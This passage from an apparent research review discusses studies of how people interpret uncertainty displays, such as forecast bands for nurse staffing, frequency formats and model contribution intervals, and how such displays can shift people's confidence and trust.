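Rollwagen and colleagues found that hospital staff struggled with intervals even in a simple task. Sixteen nurses and ward managers saw forecasts of patients' care needs and staff absences, with a shaded band showing the 95% prediction interval. A note explained that a wider band meant more uncertainty.

Participants scored 0.94 out of 1 on average when finding the days that needed a staffing change. They scored only 0.38 when asked which days had the least uncertain forecast of care needs, and 0.31 when asked which had the most uncertain forecast of absences. The two uncertainty questions required only comparing the widths of the bands, which is simpler than deciding whether two features can be separated.

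The band also reduced participants' confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7, without significantly changing their accuracy on the questions they answered both with and without it. Lower confidence could be appropriate if the forecasts are unreliable. But the researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks, so the experiment can't show how confident participants should have been.

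Expressing uncertainty as a frequency may help. According to Rollwagen and colleagues, Cao and colleagues found that this format helped people judge when to rely on a model in a skin cancer screening task. In the example, a chart could show that A ranked above B in about 88 of 100 resampled datasets. This is easier to understand than a standard error, but readers may take 88 out of 100 as conclusive, even though A's lead isn't statistically significant. Tests would need to check whether readers recognise that the order is unsettled, as well as whether they find the format clear.

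### Readers may trust the ranking more

People can also use uncertainty to justify what they already believe. One person interviewed by Wang and colleagues believed that a wine's low vinegar taint should raise its quality score. The system gave the low taint a contribution of −0.1, with an uncertainty of 1.0. She took this as support for her view and raised her estimate of the wine's quality by a full point, although the interval gave no more reason to raise the estimate than to lower it.

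A detailed display may also make a system look more trustworthy. In one of the team's pilot studies, people who could read graphs well trusted the system more when its chart included uncertainty curves. The reduced checking in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment may be another sign of this effect. One participant who saw uncertainty for each reasoning step didn't check the answer because the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information.

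Readers are sometimes right to trust a ranking more after seeing its uncertainty. A geneticist who learns that both A and B securely outrank C should rely more on that comparison. But the geneticist may also become more confident about things the interval doesn't cover, such as whether A causes the disease. Stating what the analyst varied to compute the interval might prevent this. An experiment to test that would have to include precise rankings that are misleading as well as precise rankings that are correct.
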